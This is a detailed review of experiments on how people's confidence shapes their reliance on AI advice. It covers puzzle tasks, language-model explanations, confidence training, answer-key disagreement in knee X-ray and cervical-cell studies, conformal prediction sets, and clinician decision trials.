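In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students did visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a grid. They chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own. The screen listed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

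In 206 trials, the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of these trials when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adoption by about 0.58 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75).

The direction of this result is fairly secure, but the two percentages are less so. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. Average confidence was 3.66, so probably only a few trials had the lowest rating, and 81.8% could be as few as nine out of 11. The analysis also mixes differences between puzzles with differences between people. Students who think highly of their own reasoning may also dislike taking advice.

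Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar pattern when people could choose whether to ask for advice. Their 200 participants planned events such as a camping trip and could press a button to see suggestions from ChatGPT. Participants were more likely to ask if they had less confidence in themselves or more confidence in AI.

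### When acting on confidence helps

Keeping the answers one is sure of is a good policy only if one tends to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 20 two-option questions, and each is right on ten. The person keeps the ten answers they are sure of and takes the AI's answer on the other ten.

| Right answers among the ten the person is sure of | Right answers kept | Right answers taken from the AI | Total right out of 20 |
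|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In every row, the person adopts the AI's answer 0% of the time when sure and 100% of the time when unsure. But someone who is usually wrong when sure gets four answers right, and would have gotten ten right by either always following the AI or always ignoring it.

It is unclear which row the students in the puzzle experiment resemble. In another analysis of 206 trials, Cohen and colleagues report that after seeing the AI's answer, students were right 64.81% of the time when the AI was right and 33.67% of the time when it was wrong. Those percentages fit 70 of 108 trials and 33 of 98. If these are the same 206 disagreements, the students got 103 right and would have got 108 right by always adopting the AI's answer, so being selective gained them nothing overall. Cohen and colleagues warn that resisting advice is not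 the same as relying on it well.

Discrimination matters for the AI's stated confidence too. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates the two perfectly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from AIs whose confidence differed in AUC. With an AI that was 66% accurate, people were right 67% of the time when its AUC was 0.5 and 78% when it was 0.99. People also reached 78% with an AI that was only 55% accurate but had an AUC of 0.99. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

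### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the percentage chance that each answer was correct. These estimates measure confidence in the AI's answer rather than one's own, but the two were often close because participants then chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

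In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models normally give. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

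The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than people got from the explanations.

To measure calibration, the researchers used the expected calibration error. It sorts ratings into bands, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

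Here n_b is the number of ratings in band b and N is the total. If someone rates ten answers at 60% confidence and six are right, and rates another ten at 90% and seven are right, the gaps are 0 and 20 points and the error is 10 points. With GPT-3.5, people's error was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated, and their AUC was only slightly higher (0.60 against 0.58), which could be due to chance.

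The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all. People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with the bare phrase. But the average AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC.

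Both AUCs were probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues assigned the phrases "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to the model's answers without regard to its actual confidence. The phrases therefore raised or lowered people's ratings in ways unrelated to whether the answers were correct. When the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved.

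Even then, people's own answers were no more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants who suspected that an answer was wrong seldom had a better one. The study did not show them prediction sets, which would at least have given them other answers to consider.

### Later tests of explanations

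In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, confidence and accuracy also rose at different moments. After students saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. They then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. Confidence rose to 3.81, but accuracy did not rise (48.8%). No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from having more time to settle on an answer.

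Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger test in which 320 participants each made 20 predictions with AI help, either about whether a person earned more than a certain amount or about whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned the right answer.

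People were more accurate when they were more confident, and this link was stronger for income than for exam results. Explanations did not noticeably change the link or people's accuracy. Explanations, at least in the neutral style, led people to follow the AI more, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong.

Marusich and colleagues use "calibration" for the link between confidence and accuracy, but what they measured is closer to discrimination. They measured how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, and that slope could stay the same even if explanations raised every confidence rating by one point. Their 1-to-7 scale also cannot show whether people were overconfident.

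In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with the help of AI explanations, retrieved passages or both. Those who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. Overall, people were too confident in their mistakes, rating their confidence in wrong judgements above 0.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

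### People who overestimate themselves

If people reject advice because they feel sure, those who overrate themselves should reject too much of it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people and four-option logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help.

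The 101 people who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were exactly right. Final accuracy was 45% for those who overestimated and 61% for those who estimated correctly. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice.

The method would produce some of this pattern even if self-image had no effect on reliance. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four of the six questions right. One accepts all of the AI's answers and gets four right, so the study classes that person as accurate. The other rejects two of the AI's right answers and gets only two right, so the study classes that person as overestimating. The two people differ only in how they used the advice. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people beforehand to predict their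 unaided score, then comparing that prediction with their unaided answers.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that revealed the right answers and explained any mistakes. Among the 87 people whose first estimates of their score were wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But those who had underestimated themselves went from answering 73% of the first six questions correctly to 55% of the next six. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made them think they were better than the AI, or made them less willing to rely on it by showing its mistakes.

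A simpler explanation is chance. People who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky, so they will probably score lower on the next six. Average accuracy over both sets of questions was 57%, and both groups moved towards it, with the underestimators falling to 55% and the overestimators rising from 46% to 51%. The analysis did not compare either group with similar people who had no tutorial. Over all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy on the second six questions.

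### Training people to judge their own answers

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried directly to make people's confidence more accurate. Participants read a short profile of a person, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In the first of three studies, 94 people did this with AI advice. Those with a larger calibration error made more mistakes, both when the AI was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). This doesn't show that poor calibration caused the mistakes, because if everyone reports similar confidence, the people who get the most answers wrong will automatically have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy.

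The third study was a better test because it randomly assigned 117 people to receive training or no training. After each prediction in the training session, people saw the right answer and a note on whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They later saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. In the main task, everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision.

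Trained people had a smaller calibration error than untrained people. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but they made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Their final accuracy was higher overall.

The higher accuracy may have come mostly from practice. The untrained group had seen only a few demonstration tasks, and the trained group was already more accurate before it saw any advice, with 78% of its first answers right, compared with 75% of the AI's. Ma and colleagues report less under-reliance after training, but they count every wrong final answer given despite correct advice, so anyone who gets better at the task will seem to under-rely less. Training did not significantly reduce over-reliance,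 nor did it significantly improve accuracy on cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which depends less on unaided skill.

### When to ask, and how often

In a study with no AI adviser, *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to tell real videos from deepfakes (videos made or altered with AI). People judged 40 videos from a collection called FakeAVCeleb, learning the right answer after each one, and then judged the same 40 again. They later did the same with a second collection, DFDC. They rated their confidence from 0% to 100% only once per collection, after both rounds, so the ratings can't show whether confidence changed between rounds.

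| | FakeAVCeleb | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, second round | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 77.6% | 76.7% |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.36 | 0.09 |

People's confidence exceeded their accuracy over both rounds by about 12 points on FakeAVCeleb and 13 on DFDC. But it is unclear which round they had in mind when they rated their confidence. On DFDC, the gap is 17 points if they meant the first round and 8.5 if they meant the second. Because people gave only one rating, we also can't tell whether feedback made them more or less confident.

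People who were more confident tended to be more accurate on the first collection of videos, but not clearly on the second, where the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.10 to 0.27. Everyone saw FakeAVCeleb first, so the difference could be due to the videos themselves, tiredness or practice. As with trust ratings, even a strong correlation across people would not show that each person was more confident about the videos they judged correctly.

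People's stated confidence also depends on whether they are asked before or after receiving AI advice. In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive ChatGPT's suggestions or not, and asked about their confidence before and after each plan. They had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

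Some of this added confidence may last. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone. A confidence rating at the end of a session may therefore partly reflect how confident the AI sounded. To separate the person's own view from the effect of the advice, researchers need people to rate their confidence in their first answer before the advice appears, and then in their final answer.

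### What the question itself may change

Frequently asking people about their confidence may change the decisions that researchers want to observe. The best evidence comes from the second study by Ma and colleagues, in which 241 people made income predictions without AI and rated their confidence. One group first had to say what might make their prediction wrong, another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and a third had the feedback training. All three groups were more accurate than people who only gave a rating.

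The group that considered why it might be wrong never saw the right answers, so it cannot have improved by learning from them. The researchers think that the prompts made people reason more carefully. The bets gave people an extra reason to be right, because each coin was worth half a cent. The people who only gave a rating had the worst calibration, but they thought their confidence was more appropriate than the groups with prompts about mistakes or feedback thought theirs was.

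Every group gave ratings, so the study shows the effect of the added prompts, not of the rating itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that asking for confidence may not reflect how people normally decide, and suggest that future systems could infer it from behaviour such as hesitation. A direct test would leave out the confidence question for a random half of participants. It would be especially useful for the puzzle experiment, where students had to commit to an answer and rate it before they saw the AI's. Someone who has just given an answer the highest rating may be reluctant to abandon it. If so, the confidence question would account for some of the drop in adoption from 81.8% to 35.9%.

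## Medical images, where experts disagree about the right answer

Researchers measure accuracy, over-reliance and calibration by marking people's decisions against an answer key. Experts disagree about the right answer for many medical images, so the results of an experiment can depend on which experts supplied the key. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély demonstrated this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) by scoring the same decisions against two keys.

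### The same decisions under two answer keys

The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. In two sessions 28 days apart, they judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI classifier. About half did the AI session first. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw the classifier's answer, gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

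The original labels came from a public collection of X-rays, which also supplied the classifier's training data. The labels run from 0 to 4, where 0 means no arthritis, 1 is doubtful and 2 or more is definite. By these labels, half of the 50 knees were healthy, half had arthritis and none were doubtful. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on 15.

One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the labels or the classifier's answers, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. They graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. Of the other 27, they agreed with the original diagnosis for 22 and changed five from healthy to arthritic.

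Over-reliance in this study is the share of all final decisions that matched a wrong answer from the classifier. It fell in two steps (the counts are calculated from the published rates):

1. With the original labels and all 50 images, about 398 of 2,550 decisions matched a wrong answer, which is 15.6%.
2. Dropping the 23 doubtful images removes about 241 of these. That leaves 157 of 1,377 decisions, or 11.4%.
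3. Relabelling the five images changes the score in both directions. The classifier had said "arthritis" for three of them, so 101 decisions that agreed with it become right. It had said "healthy" for the other two, so 51 decisions that agreed with it become wrong. The total is now 157 − 101 + 51 = 107, or 7.8%.

Dropping doubtful images therefore accounts for 4.2 points of the fall and relabelling for 3.6. The table also shows two other ways to handle the doubtful images. The last column shows the share of the classifier's wrong answers that students accepted.

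| Answer key | Images | Classifier wrong on | Over-reliance | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original labels, doubtful images dropped | 27 | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| New panel, doubtful images dropped | 27 | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |
| New panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 13.9% | 46% |
| New panel, doubtful counted as arthritic | 50 | 20 | 20.9% | 52% |

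The same decisions give an over-reliance rate from 7.8% to 20.9%, depending on the answer key, and the type of mistake changes too. With the doubtful images dropped, every case of over-reliance under the new key is a missed arthritis diagnosis. If doubtful images count as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases are false alarms.

Most of these cases were not changes of mind. Under the original labels, students switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice in only 59 decisions, or 2.3%. On the 27 clearer images, this stricter measure of over-reliance rose slightly, from 2.4% under the original labels to 2.9% under the new ones.

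The measured benefit of the AI also depended on which labels were used for scoring. Under the original labels, accuracy was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it (p = 0.002). On the clearer images under the new labels, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18). Much of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images. The classifier matched the original label on 15 of them, so students who followed it were usually marked right.

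None of this proves that the new key is better. Before discussion, the three readers' agreement on the five grades had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also gave higher grades on average than the original labels, and some images that received identical grades from them ended up with different final grades. The relabelling step is based on only five images. The study is good evidence that measured over-reliance is unstable, but it cannot establish the true rate.

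### Differences between students, and their confidence

On the clearer images, students accepted an average of 2.1 of the classifier's six wrong answers under the new key. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 between students. If all students had been equally likely to accept a wrong answer, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.2, so they probably differed in how readily they accepted wrong answers.

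Those differences are harder to explain. Under the original labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, and the association remained significant after correction for testing several traits. Under the new labels, the association was reversed and not significant. Baltay and colleagues treat this as a warning about small studies of personality, not as a finding about extraverts.

Students rated their confidence from 1 to 7, but the researchers did not analyse whether it tracked accuracy. The result would also depend on which answer key they used. A student who was sure that one of the five relabelled knees had arthritis would look overconfident under the original labels but well informed under the new ones. The researchers could still check whether students were less confident about the 23 images that the panel found doubtful, since this doesn't require an answer key for those images.

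The classifier's certainty score was also easy to misread. The screen showed |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability of arthritis, so a probability of 0.6 appeared as 20%. Some students may have read this as a 20% chance that the answer was right.

### Conformal sets compared with experts' labels

A prediction set could in principle suit disputed images, because it can include every diagnosis a reasonable expert might give. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conformal sets do this, using 438 small images of cervical cells from women screened in rural Kenya. Four experts each gave every image one label. The analysis used four categories: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact (a flaw in the sample or image). Agreement among the experts was only fair (kappa 0.32).

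Coverage is usually measured against one label per image, here the experts' majority choice. This can hide large differences in quality between prediction sets. For example, if three experts call an image normal and one calls it low-grade, a set that includes "normal" counts as correct whether or not it also includes "low-grade".

| Prediction set | Contains the majority label | Labels in the set that an expert gave | Experts' labels that the set includes |
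|---|---|---|---|
| {normal} | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| {normal, low-grade} | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| {normal, high-grade, artefact} | Yes | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

All three sets count as equally successful on coverage, but the third leaves out the alternative that an expert considered likely and includes two that nobody chose.

Hagos and colleagues tried three conformal methods with three image classifiers. These results are for one classifier with a coverage target of 95%. The simplest method uses the score from the squirrel example, and the second is RAPS without its penalty for long sets.

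| Method | Coverage of majority label | Average labels per set | Labels in the set that an expert gave | Experts' labels that the set includes | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest score | 92% | 1.69 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| RAPS without penalty | 96% | 2.08 | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| RAPS | 98% | 2.21 | 69% | 78% | 27% |

The method with the highest coverage had the fewest exact matches. On average, 31% of the labels in a RAPS set were labels no expert had given. The sets were better at showing how much experts disagreed than what they disagreed about. For the method in the second row, the set contained as many different labels as the experts had given for 93% of images, but the same labels for only 29%, so nearly two thirds of the sets had the right size but at least one wrong label.

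An exact match is a strict test, and conformal prediction does not guarantee one. A fifth expert might have chosen one of the "extra" labels, and a single careless answer from one of the four would prevent a match. Hagos and colleagues warn that extra labels could mislead clinicians, but the study did not test this because nobody made decisions with the sets.

An abstract on skin pathology in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes prediction sets that contained the consensus label in 89.8% of 407 cases. In 56 cases where pathologists split three to two, the sets included the minority's label 64.3% of the time, so a pathologist in the minority would have found their own diagnosis missing from about one in three of those sets.

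Prediction sets can miss their coverage target even for the majority label if the answer key changes between calibration and use. With an 80% target, the simplest method covered only 68% to 71% of the cervical images. The test images came from different slides than the calibration images, and the same four experts labelled every test image but not every calibration image. Either difference could have contributed to the shortfall. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) reports a similar problem with lung scans, where predictions became unreliable because the experts' consensus differed between the training and test data.

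### How clinicians might use a set

Researchers who interviewed clinicians about conformal sets identified two uses. A doctor might rule in a condition if it is the only one in the set, or rule out a dangerous condition if the set does not include it.

High average coverage is not enough to rule out a diagnosis. Only 39 of the 438 cervical images had a majority label of high-grade abnormality. Sets with 95% coverage could miss the right label on about 22 images, and all 22 could be high-grade without violating the average guarantee. In that case, a clinician who used the sets to rule out high-grade abnormalities would miss more than half of them.

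### Experiments with clinicians

Very few experiments have tested whether specialists make better decisions with prediction sets. Most of the evidence comes from paid online workers, including some whom researchers called experts. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* by Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) is the closest test, in which 62 cardiologists interpreted heart tracings with either a single suggested answer or a set. The cardiologists with sets were more accurate, particularly on complex cases (d = 0.53) and among those with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67).

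An effect size of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen cardiologist shown prediction sets would outperform one shown single answers about 65% of the time. If that figure compares two groups of 31, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1. The study used a "Wizard-of-Oz" design, in which researchers stand in for a working AI system, so it does not show how well cardiologists would do with sets from a real model. The published summary gives no accuracy percentages or confidence ratings.

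A larger experiment found no clear benefit from a short list, though the list contained treatments instead of diagnoses and had no coverage guarantee. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical-care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five other specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

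| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice differed significantly from no advice, and the gap between one recommendation and several options was not significant either (p = 0.14). Physicians shown several options chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, but they did not follow good lists significantly more often than poor ones. Physicians shown one recommendation often modified it when it was poor, choosing a similar but better treatment. Some physicians disliked lists whose options conflicted. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

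The five specialists who set this answer key had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings were more than three points apart on a seven-point scale. But they set the key before the trial, so the physicians' choices could not influence it.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians written medical histories for 20 cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the final diagnosis in ten of the cases. Half of the physicians had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

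The physicians said the right answer was on the list for 87 of 100 lists that contained it, but also for 64 of 100 that did not. Similarly, participants in the study by Babbar and colleagues were about as confident with misleading sets as with good ones. The physicians were right more often when they had judged the list correctly (54.5%) than when they had not (20.8%), although easier cases could explain some of that difference.

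Physicians who had to judge the AI's list were no more accurate than those who did not. They included the right diagnosis among their own answers in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the other group. They estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the other group estimated it at 45%. Its true accuracy in these cases was 50%. (The paper calls these estimates averages, but the individual ratings suggest that 72.5% is a median.) With ten physicians in each group, chance could explain both differences.

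Those percentages describe confidence in the AI, not in the physicians' own diagnoses. In studies where the AI gives a single recommendation, clinicians have rated their own confidence. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images, and their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 6 with AI support. Without AI, women were less confident than men (3.8 against 4.1), but with AI they were slightly more accurate. Using confidence to decide whose diagnoses to trust would have tended to favour the less accurate group.

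In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' confidence was 12% higher when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave only the diagnosis. Their confidence varied little with the AI's, averaging 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was unsure.

### When clinicians' decisions become the answer key

Outside experiments, the only recorded answer is often the clinician's own decision, made after seeing the AI's output. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, describes 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. If the clinician's choice counts as the truth, this figure is both the adoption rate and the coverage of the lists. Over-reliance then can't be detected, because every wrong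 suggestion that a clinician accepts is counted as correct. The review therefore treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

Follow-up tests can provide a partly independent way to judge whether a reading was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the system flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This fall could reflect justified trust or growing over-reliance, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

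The researchers therefore looked at later scans of the same patients. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the system did not flag, the radiologist and the system both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong. But treatment can also dissolve a real clot within that time, and patients who get a second scan may differ from those who do not.
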